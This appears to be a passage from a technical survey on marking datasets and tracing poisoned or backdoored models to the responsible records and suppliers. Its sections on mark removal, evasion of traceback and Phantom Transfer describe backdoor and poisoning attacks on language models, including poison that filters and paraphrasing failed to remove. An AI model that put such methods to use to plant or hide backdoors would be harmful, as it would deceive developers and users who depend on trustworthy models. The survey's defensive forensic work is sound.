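Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, designed a mark that a dataset's owner can check for in a model they can only query. The owner creates several secret keys, each a picture of random noise paired with a randomly chosen label. The owner then alters a few ordinary images in the dataset so that a model trained on them tends to give each noise picture its secret label. The noise pictures never enter the dataset.

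A program finds the right alterations by computing gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. It adjusts a group of ordinary images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the key's, so training on the images has much the same effect as training on the key.

To test a suspect model, the owner shows it the noise pictures and counts how many secret labels appear among its ten best guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that never saw the marked data has a 1% chance with each key. With K keys, the probability of m or more hits is:

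p = Σᵢ₌ₘᴷ C(K, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99ᴷ⁻ⁱ

The experiments used ten keys. One or more hits would occur by chance about 10% of the time, two or more 0.4% of the time, and nine or more about once in 10¹⁷ tests.

When the owner altered 0.1% of ImageNet (about 1,280 images), models trained on it matched an average of 8.75 of the ten keys. At 0.01%, the result was not statistically significant. The paper's p-value for the 0.1% case, about 10⁻⁶⁰, combines results from four separately trained models. An investigator with one suspect model would get a weaker but still overwhelming result.

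This success depended on the owner correctly guessing how the other party would train. When the owner prepared the marks with one type of network and the other party trained a different type, the combined p-values were between 0.002 and 0.08. The program also kept only the best ten of twenty candidate keys, so the remaining labels were no longer purely random, which may weaken the guarantee slightly. Testing the keys on a few models known not to have been trained on the marked data would show whether this matters.

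### Traces of watermarked text

To watermark its text, a language model favours words from a "green" list, which depends at each point on the secret key and the preceding words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a second model trained on such text picks up the preference.

Llama-2-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in total. The green list contained a quarter of the vocabulary and depended on the two preceding tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on mixtures with 0% to 100% watermarked examples.

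In the most sensitive version of the test, an investigator feeds marked text to the suspect model and counts how often its most likely next token is green. For a model that never learned from marked text, this should happen a quarter of the time. The team scored 225,000 predictions, of which about 56,250 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 205. With so many predictions, even a green share of 25.4%, or 57,130 tokens, would have a p-value of about one in 100,000.

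The amount of marked data needed depends on what the investigator has:

| Access to the suspect model | Marked text available for the test | Marked share of the fine-tuning data | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The text used in training | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Queries only | The text used in training | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | Other text with the same watermark | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
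| Queries only | Other text with the same watermark | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

A supplier who keeps a copy of each delivery can run a stronger test, because they can use the exact sentences the model may have learned.

The strength of the trace also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. With one token, the trace was very strong (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴). With four, it was much weaker (p ≈ 0.04), even though all the training text was marked. A particular sequence of four tokens rarely repeats, so the model has little opportunity to learn which words follow it.

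Evidence from pretraining is less consistent. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) reworded three standard sets of test questions to embed a watermark, then added them to the 10 billion tokens used to train 1-billion-parameter models. Their test for the watermark gave a p-value of 0.001 when the leaked questions had inflated a model's score on one of the sets, ARC-Easy, by 5%.

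*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a less successful trial of the same kind of test. Each question appeared four times in 2 billion tokens of training text, but the test missed the leak, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.13. The paper's own method detected the leak by comparing how well the model predicted the published wording of a text with how well it predicted other wordings that the owner kept private. The trial suggests that a few repetitions may not be enough, although the researchers who ran it had invented a rival method and chose the strength of the watermark themselves.

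*Leave No TRACE* (2025) presents a test that only needs to query the model. It gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ for a model fine-tuned on a watermarked instruction dataset, and about 10⁻³⁶ after the model had trained further on a much larger unmarked one. Both results are strong, but the paper plots detection strength for training sets in which half or all of the examples were marked, and a supplier would rarely provide that much of a developer's data. The two studies by Sander and colleagues also used models with at most 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

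### Keeping false alarms under control

A p-value is only as reliable as its assumption about how models behave when they haven't learned from marked text. In their fine-tuning experiments, Sander and colleagues found that a careless version of the test gave false positives with near certainty. When they prompted models that had never learned from marked text and scored the answers, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ instead of about 0.5.

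The false alarms came from the prompts, which were watermarked. A model often repeats phrases from its prompt, so its answers contained green tokens it had copied. The team stopped scoring any token whose preceding words appeared in the prompt, and counted each combination of words only once. The average p-value for models not trained on watermarked text then rose to 0.42 with queries and 0.46 with access to the weights.

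Watermarks that work by selection can also cause false alarms. WaterMax, for example, writes several versions of a passage and keeps the one that scores highest. The words are still ones a language model would naturally choose, so a similar model that was never trained on the text will predict many of the same green words. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports a p-value of one in a million for such a model tested on WaterMax text, compared with 0.93 and 0.76 for two methods that apply the mark token by token. A supplier who wants to use the mark as evidence should therefore choose a token-by-token method.

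For some marks, nobody can calculate how a model that never learned from the marked data should score. The alternative is to run the test on several such models and compare their scores with the suspect's, as *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) does. This takes a lot of compute, and with 20 such models, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 21, even if the suspect scores higher than all of them.

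Investigators can also misread a valid p-value. It is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the one observed if the model did not train on the marked questions. In the benchmark study, Sander and colleagues wrongly describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on them. Some models that did not train on the questions will get a low p-value by chance, so an auditor who tests many models or many suppliers' marks needs a stricter threshold, as with codes read from images.

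### A separate mark for each supplier

To name a source, the developer needs marks that can still be told apart after one model has learned from all of them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking*, recommend that data providers put a unique message into every copy they distribute, using a mark that survives training and can later identify the buyer. Their paper is a survey, and they did not test such a system. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) mentions WASA, a framework that embeds marks in a language model's output to identify the source.

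The benchmark study comes closest to a direct test. It used a different secret key for each of the three sets of questions, so each set had its own green lists and p-value. In principle, eight suppliers could each have their own key, and a test with supplier 5's key would detect only supplier 5's data. However, the team added all three sets to the training data together, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test distinguishes a source in the training data from one that wasn't.

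The gap is larger for images. Bouaziz and colleagues leave models trained on several marked datasets to future work. Sablayrolles and colleagues' method could give each supplier its own secret directions. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they should interfere little with each other. This is plausible, but a developer would have to test it.

### More data than a poisoner needs

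Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, whereas most of these marks need thousands of records.

| What someone puts into the data | Share of the training data | Approximate amount | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radioactive marks in ImageNet | 1% | 12,800 images | Usually detected |
| Taggants in ImageNet | 0.1% | 1,280 images | Detected if the networks are similar |
| Taggants in ImageNet | 0.01% | 128 images | Not detected |
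| Watermarked fine-tuning text | 1% | 1,000 examples, 140,000 tokens | Detected if the investigator has the text |
| Poisoned pretraining documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Backdoor works |

The shares exaggerate the difference for text. The 1,000 watermarked examples contained fewer tokens than the 250 poisoned documents, but they were part of a small fine-tuning set that the model was trained on three times. Nobody in these studies showed that 420,000 marked tokens would leave a detectable trace among the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model.

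Poison needs less data than a mark partly because an attacker can choose something easy for the model to learn, such as a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A mark has to be faint enough that it doesn't spoil the data or attract attention. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried putting the noise pictures and their labels directly into the training set. When these made up 0.01% of the data, the models matched all ten keys. Anyone who looked at those records would notice them, so this method suits a developer who marks data openly and controls the training, but not an owner trying to catch a thief.

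In the running example, supplier 5's images make up 12.5% of the dataset, which is more than most of these tests require, but the 250 altered records make up only 0.024%. If supplier 5 marked its entire delivery, a test might show that the model used it, but the altered records would contribute almost nothing to the result. A negative test therefore doesn't rule out tampering by a source, because a new source that supplied only those 250 records could plant a backdoor without leaving a detectable mark.

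### Removing the marks

Someone who trains on stolen data has a reason to remove the marks first. *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) describes a way to do this that doesn't require knowing which images are marked or how the marks work. The method starts with a small reference set in which most images are clean. It then makes small changes to all the other images until the distribution of their features is similar to that of the reference set.

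Purification was tested on radioactive marks in 10% of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. Without purification, the test detected the marks in all 20 models at a threshold of 0.05, at which one in 20 unmarked models would test positive by chance. After purification, it detected them in between 2 and 10 of 20 models, mostly depending on how large and clean the reference set was. Purification lowered the models' accuracy from 71% to between 65.5% and 69%, a loss some developers would accept.

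An owner might respond by making the marks fainter, so that the program detects less to correct. When Huang and colleagues tested this, purification became slightly less effective, but so did the marks.

The same program also removes poison, so a developer who purifies all incoming data to guard against backdoors may unintentionally erase the suppliers' marks. This is hard to avoid because poison and marks are both small, deliberate changes designed to influence a model. Taggants even use a technique from research on poisoning attacks.

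Some owners poison their own data so that nobody can train on it without permission. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) proposes that these owners also add a watermark, which authorised users can detect with a key. Users read the watermark from the data before training, not from the finished model, so it can warn them about an owner's protective poison. It does not help against attackers, because they have no reason to add one.

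Filtering out suspicious records works less well against taggants than purification does against radioactive marks. Bouaziz and colleagues ran three detectors designed to find poisoned images. One flagged 6.9% of the altered images and 7.7% of all images, and the other two also did little better than chance. But the altered images tended to have similar features, so someone patient enough to look through groups of similar images might find them.

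Further training weakens the trace left by watermarked text. In their 2024 study, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that was 10% watermarked, then fine-tuned it again on text written by people. The p-value became ten million times larger, rising from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, though a p-value that small would still convince most people. They describe this change as dividing the significance level by two, but only the exponent roughly halved.

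They also suggest paraphrasing the text before training, or adding noise during training to limit each example's influence, but give no figures for either. Paraphrasing should work well, since each green list depends on the exact tokens before it and a new wording replaces most of them. They say an investigator with enough data may still detect a weakened trace, but more data may not always help, because they also found that p-values level off after a certain number of tokens.

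The code in an image generator is harder to remove from the model itself. Yu and colleagues rounded the generator's weights and added noise to them. By the time the decoder's accuracy had fallen below 75%, a standard measure of error in the pictures had risen more than sixfold. These tests don't rule out a more selective attack. Sablayrolles and colleagues concede that someone who knows about their method could probably find the secret direction by analysing the features. They claim resistance only to people who train on the data as usual.

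### Training on the data and causing the fault

Suppose each of the eight suppliers marks its delivery in a way that survives training, and the finished model has a backdoor. An investigator tests for each mark, and all eight tests are positive because the developer trained on all eight deliveries. The investigator still doesn't know which delivery contained the 250 altered records, or whether they came from a ninth source that didn't mark its data.

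A single positive test would be equally weak evidence that supplier 5 was to blame. It would show that the model had probably learned from supplier 5's data, and supplier 5 may have sold the data for that purpose. The backdoor could come from any other record. Even if the poison was in supplier 5's images, an intruder may have put it there after delivery.

The model may have learned from supplier 5 only indirectly. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that their mark passed from one model to another trained on its outputs. A developer who trains on a competitor's outputs could therefore inherit the marks of the competitor's suppliers. The same could happen if someone trains on generated pictures from the web that carry Yu and colleagues' code.

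To show that supplier 5's data caused the fault, an investigator needs evidence about what the model would have done without that data. The most direct evidence would come from retraining the model without it and checking whether the backdoor disappears, which none of the mark tests does.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) show in *DataDignity* that tracing a model's answer to its source is hard even when the training data is known. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects and trained nine language models on all of them. They then asked the models questions and tried to identify the article that supported each answer. The best existing search method placed the right article among its top ten 37% of the time on average, and their own method did so 52% of the time. Because the subjects were invented, only one article could support each answer, which made the results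 easier to judge. In an ordinary dataset, many documents may support the same answer, and the closest match may not be the one the model learned it from.

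## From a model's misbehaviour back to the responsible records and their source

Retraining the model without supplier 5's data would show whether that data caused a fault. An investigator with no particular suspect might have to retrain once for every supplier, and would still not know which records were responsible. Several systems can instead trace one wrong output back to the records behind it, with less computation and without any mark in the data.

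### Similar records and their contributors

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that lets organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. Each contributor encrypts its records and sends them to a secure enclave, which decrypts them for training. The enclave rejects data that changed on the way or came from an unregistered sender. But a registered contributor can still send poisoned data, and the other contributors can't spot it because they never see the records.

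After training, CalTrain stores each record's feature fingerprint, label, source and hash. The fingerprint is the list of numbers that the model's second-to-last layer produces for the record. In the face-recognition model that Gu and colleagues tested, it had 2,622 numbers. For the running example, fingerprints of that length would take up about 11 gigabytes at four bytes per number, roughly a tenth of the dataset's size.

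When a user reports a wrong prediction, the investigator:

1. runs the input through the model again and notes the wrong label and the input's feature fingerprint;
2. searches the stored records with that label for the fingerprints closest to the input's;
3. looks up who contributed those records and asks for the originals;
4. hashes the files they send and compares the results with the stored hashes.

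The last step stops a guilty contributor from handing over a clean picture in place of the poisoned one. It can't force a contributor to hand over anything, so CalTrain depends on contributors' agreement to cooperate.

The tested model had a backdoor that made it identify anyone as the actor A. J. Buckley if the photograph had a small stamp in the corner. For a stamped photograph of Ridley Scott, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For a stamped photograph of Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine closest included poisoned images and three women's faces mislabelled as Buckley. Gu and colleagues then looked through the 1,000 images listed for Buckley in the original dataset. Only 49.7% showed him, 24.3% were apparently mislabelled, and the links to the rest no longer worked.

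The search finds similar records, which may not have caused the misbehaviour. It always returns the closest records, each with its contributor's name, even if the model simply made a mistake. Gu and colleagues present three example queries but no overall rate of correct and false leads.

### Removing records to see whether the fault remains

A stronger test is to make the model forget some of its training data and see whether it still makes the same mistake. Testing one record at a time wouldn't work well, because a backdoor usually depends on many records together, and removing one leaves the others in place. Testing every possible group would take far too long. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, narrow the search by repeatedly splitting the data in two:

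1. For each training record, a program computes how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model unlearned that record. Records with similar effects on the weights end up close together.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the records into two groups.
3. The program makes the model unlearn one group. It trains the model further so that it gives every class the same probability on those records, while keeping its usual answers on the rest.
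4. It shows the new model the input that caused the fault. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group is innocent and the program discards it.
5. It splits the remaining records again and continues until it can't split or discard any more. The records left over are the suspects.

Step 4 compares two losses, where a low loss means that the model is confident in the wrong label:

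ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

Here x is the input, y is the wrong label, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after unlearning. In one test, the original model's loss was 0.09. Unlearning an unpoisoned group lowered the loss to 0.02, because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Unlearning a poisoned group raised it to 6.91.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks. Three changed both the content and the label of training records, and the other three left the labels correct. In the results below, precision is the share of suspected records that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the method found.

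| Attack | What the poisoned records contain | Training data | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | A yellow square and a wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNet | The same | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan | A patch optimised for the model, and a wrong label | VGGFace | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical Backdoor | A person wearing glasses, and a wrong name | Wenger Face | 99.5% | 97.1% |
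| Bullseye Polytope | Faint changes to the pixels | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | The same | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | Faint changes to the pixels | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | The same | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware Backdoor | Altered features of program files | EMBER | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The figures usually quoted for the method, 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall, are therefore its worst results rather than its averages. The slowest search, through 2.6 million face images, took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

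The poisoned records that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack's success. In the glasses attack, removing those records lowered the success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned records lowered it by 1.02%. An investigator who wants to identify everyone involved might still care about the missed records, since some could be an accomplice's ineffective poison.

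The three attacks with wrong labels poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than the 250 records in the running example. In the ImageNet test of BadNet, that was about 128,000 images, and the method wrongly flagged roughly 1,150 clean ones, or 0.1% of all the clean images. If it flagged the same share of clean records in the running example, it would flag about 1,050 of them alongside the 250 altered ones. This estimate is probably too high, because precision stayed just as high against the attacks with correct labels, which used fewer poisoned records.

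Counting suspects by supplier would help even in that case. If the wrongly suspected records were spread evenly across all eight suppliers, seven of them would have about 131 suspect records each, and supplier 5 would have about 380. An investigator could identify the right delivery without being sure about any single record in it.

### Attackers who expect an investigation

An attacker who knows the method can design the poisoned data to disrupt the clustering. Shan and colleagues simulated several such attacks, giving the attackers access to all the training data and details of the traceback method.

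In one attack, the attacker altered the poisoned records so that their effect on the weights looked more like that of clean records. Against the face-recognition model, precision fell only to 95.9%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%. When the attacker disguised the records further, the attack failed completely.

Adding 10,000 harmless "helper" records to fill the gap between the poisoned and clean groups did more damage to the tracing, lowering its precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also lowered the attack's success rate to 21%. The 5.7-point drop in precision doesn't fit Shan and colleagues' statement that no countermeasure reduced performance by as much as 4%. The result still favours the investigator, but one in 17 of the records flagged as poisoned was clean.

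Splitting the poison into two groups weakened the attack less, and the attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time. But the split did little to hinder tracing, because records that teach the model the same false association tend to stay together, and the precision of tracing never fell below 97.3%.

The investigator also has to check that poisoning caused the error. An attacker can fool a clean model by making small changes to an input, and all models make some mistakes. Shan and colleagues argue that such errors depend on the model as a whole, so unlearning either half of the data should disturb them. If the first round clears neither group, the program rules out poisoning. It did so correctly for all 2,000 manipulated inputs and 500 ordinary errors in their tests.

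Shan and colleagues didn't test a false-flag attack, in which someone designs an input so that the search leads to an innocent supplier's records. This would be harder than fooling a finished model with an altered input and would require access to the training data, but a supplier's competitor might have a motive to try it. The researchers recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

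### Tracing influence through the training run

Influence methods estimate how much each training record contributed to a prediction. A common approach takes copies of the model saved during training and, for each copy, computes one gradient for the record and another for the suspicious output. If the gradients point the same way, training on the record pushed the model towards that output.

This approach often overlooks backdoors. A model learns a simple trigger quickly, after which the poisoned records have a very low loss and therefore very short gradients. The usual calculation multiplies by the gradients' lengths, so these records seem unimportant.

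In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) showed that influence methods can miss the training records responsible for a model's misbehaviour. They added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Models trained on the mixture classified every new zero as an airplane, while models trained without the zeros split them almost evenly between the two classes, so the added records were clearly responsible. None of the existing influence methods reliably ranked them among the five most influential records.

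Their correction is to ignore the gradients' lengths and compare only their directions:

GAS(i) = Σₜ (ηₜ / b) × cos(gᵢₜ, gₜ)

At saved copy t, gᵢₜ is the gradient for training record i, and gₜ is the gradient for the suspicious input, labelled with the model's answer. The learning rate ηₜ sets how far the model moved at each step, and b is the batch size. With this correction, the five highest-ranked records were consistently zeros.

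The same scores can help find an attack before anyone reports a wrong output. When an attacker has targeted an input, a small group of training records has an unusually strong influence on the model's output, whereas very few records stand out for an ordinary input. Hammoudeh and Lowd rank the inputs under review by how extreme that group's influence is. The developer still has to include a targeted input in the review, which is difficult if the trigger is unknown.

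Once the program has chosen an input, it removes the most influential records, retrains the model and repeats the process until the model stops giving the wrong answer.

| Attack | Poisoned records removed | Clean records removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in image recognition | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned text for sentiment analysis | 99.6% | 0.02% |
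| Poisoned images with correct labels | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The program keeps removing records until the attack fails on the chosen input, so that failure is guaranteed. Stopping there works well for repairing the model but poorly for an investigation, since a third of the poison may still be in the dataset. The percentages also make the list of removed records look more accurate than it is. In the text test, the program removed 0.02% of the 67,349 clean records, or about 13, which was roughly one in five of all the records it removed.

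The text attack used 50 poisoned records, or 0.07% of the data, which is much closer to the running example than the 10% in Shan and colleagues' backdoor tests. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to perform poorly at around 10%, because the poisoned records would be too common to stand out. The method may also miss an attack with very few poisoned records, or one whose records influence the model no more than clean ones do.

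They tried to create poison of that last kind by having an attacker minimise the influence score while preparing the images. The method's score for finding poisoned records, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The small drop is encouraging because this was the attack their method had handled worst, although the attacker could only approximate the influence score.

### When the investigator can't see the data

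In federated learning, contributors (called clients) keep their records on their own machines. In each round, a server sends the clients the current model, and they train it on their records and return the changes to its weights. The server combines these changes into a new model. The server has no records to search, but each change comes from a known client, so it can trace a fault directly to a source.

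Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, call their method FLForensics. During training, the server saves the model and the clients' changes every few rounds. After someone reports a wrong output, it gives client i the score:

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Here x is the input, y is the wrong label, wₜ is the model in saved round t, αₜ is the learning rate and gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the client's change to the weights. A positive score means that, overall, the client's changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

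An honest client can also have a high score. If a backdoor makes the model label pictures as birds, a client with thousands of genuine bird pictures will have pushed the model towards that label too. FLForensics therefore computes a second score with random noise in place of the suspicious input. The honest client has pushed the model towards "bird" for almost any input, so both of its scores are high. The attacker's effect is specific to the suspicious input, so only the first score is high. FLForensics groups clients with similar pairs of scores and classifies the groups that fit the attacker's pattern as malicious.

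In tests with three attacks on five datasets, the method classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly. Most tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In one attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the method wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest clients as malicious when it used only the first score. Adding the second score reduced that number to zero.

These results depend on the attack being effective. With a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels, the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and accused ten honest ones. An investigator who starts from an error that poisoning didn't cause could therefore end up with a list of innocent clients. Jia and colleagues suggest treating the error as unrelated to poisoning if the two scores are similar for every suspicious group.

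Attackers can also poison only some rounds. When each of the 20 malicious clients attacked with a 20% probability per round, the method missed seven of them, but the attack's success rate dropped from 68% to 20%.

Storage may be a bigger obstacle for large models. Saving 150 rounds for the small CIFAR-10 model took 15 gigabytes. With 100 clients and a model of one billion parameters, the same number of rounds would take about 60 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. With only ten saved rounds, the method still classified 97% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10, but it made three false accusations.

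*UTrace* (2024) addresses a stricter form of private training, in which several servers compute on encrypted shares of the data and none can read a record. It compares gradients, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, but combines the scores of each contributor's most relevant records into one. Averaging over all the records could hide a few poisoned ones in a large, mostly clean contribution. The servers save gradient information during training, so they can trace a fault even after the contributors have left. The evaluation covered ten attacks on image, text and malware data.

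### Wrong answers from a document collection

Tracing is easier when a system looks up documents at run time. The investigator can log which documents the system retrieved, remove some of them and ask the question again, without retraining the model. Five documents have only 32 possible subsets, so the investigator can test them all.

Testing combinations of documents matters because attackers often plant several for the same question. PoisonedRAG planted five, so removing one would leave four that support the same false answer. If the system replaces the removed document with the next one on its list, that one may be poisoned too.

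*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces RAGForensics, which searches the collection for poisoned documents in rounds. In each round, it retrieves documents for the question and asks a language model to judge which are poisoned. This method does not need the answering model's weights, but it relies on a language model to judge text that an attacker may have written to mislead language models.

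*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) relies less on that judgement. Its method, RAGOrigin, scores each candidate document on how highly the system ranked it, how closely it matches the question and how strongly it influences the wrong answer, then groups the documents by score. The tests covered 15 attacks on seven datasets, including attacks designed to evade the method and cases with several attackers.

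The log should include a hash of each retrieved document as well as its address, because the attacker may restore the original text once the false answer has had its intended effect. A collection with a complete edit history would then show which account made the change.

### What an investigation depends on

All these methods need a wrong output, or at least a set of inputs that includes one that caused a wrong output. The investigator needs the exact input, since a description may leave out the trigger. A company that deletes users' queries after a few days may lose the evidence before anyone complains.

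The methods also need material saved from training. Shan and colleagues' method requires the complete training data, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's requires saved copies of the model as well. CalTrain and FLForensics don't need a central copy of the data, because they store fingerprints or weight changes instead. A developer who keeps only the finished model can't use any of these methods.

The last step, tracing the records to their source, needs a table of where each record came from. Deduplication can make this table inaccurate. If two suppliers deliver the same picture and the developer keeps one copy, the table should list both suppliers, or it may point to the wrong one. If a record's source is missing from the table, an embedded mark may still identify the delivery.

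An attacker who can edit the table can turn a correct search into a false accusation, so signed provenance records matter here. They also show whether the records the search found have changed since the supplier signed for them.

Even complete records won't reveal every cause. Shan and colleagues exclude attackers who change the model's weights directly. They also exclude attacks like Shumailov's, which reorder clean data and leave no poisoned records to find.

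### Poison in ordinary-looking text

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on language models in which the poisoned training examples look like ordinary answers. It builds on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for something, by training on another model's text about unrelated subjects. Filters couldn't remove the poison even when their designer knew exactly how it had entered the dataset. Having a different model paraphrase every example didn't stop it either. The attack worked on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and could plant behaviour that appeared only after a password.

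These experiments tested filters rather than traceback, but they suggest that any search based on resemblance may work poorly. If a model starts praising a politician after training on poisoned answers about cooking, the records closest to its praise are likely to be harmless texts about politics. Methods based on unlearning or gradients might do better, because the poisoned examples must still change the model. This needs testing, particularly since each example may change it very little.

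The successful tests of tracing also used small models. The text model in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments had 125 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters, so the calculation is possible at that scale, but they were studying how models generalise, not looking for planted poison. In Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier's test, where the right article was known, the best method ranked it in the top ten only about half the time.

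The retrieval methods are an exception, since they can work with a large language model without examining its weights or training data. They can trace only what the system looked up, so they can't explain a fault the model learned in training.

For a large model, tracing a fault to a supplier may be more realistic than tracing it to a record. If one of eight suppliers is responsible, the developer can find it in three retraining runs by leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time. This could work even for poison like *Phantom Transfer*'s, because nobody has to recognise the bad examples. The repeated retraining is affordable for fine-tuning, where runs are short, but rarely for pretraining.

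The shortcut can wrongly clear a supplier when two suppliers have delivered poisoned data. Suppose suppliers 2 and 5 each deliver 250 poisoned documents, and either set alone is enough for the backdoor to work. The developer leaves out suppliers 1 to 4, sees that the backdoor remains and wrongly concludes that all four are innocent. To guard against this, the developer should retrain once more on everything except the data from the supplier it has identified. If the backdoor is still there, another source must also have supplied poison.
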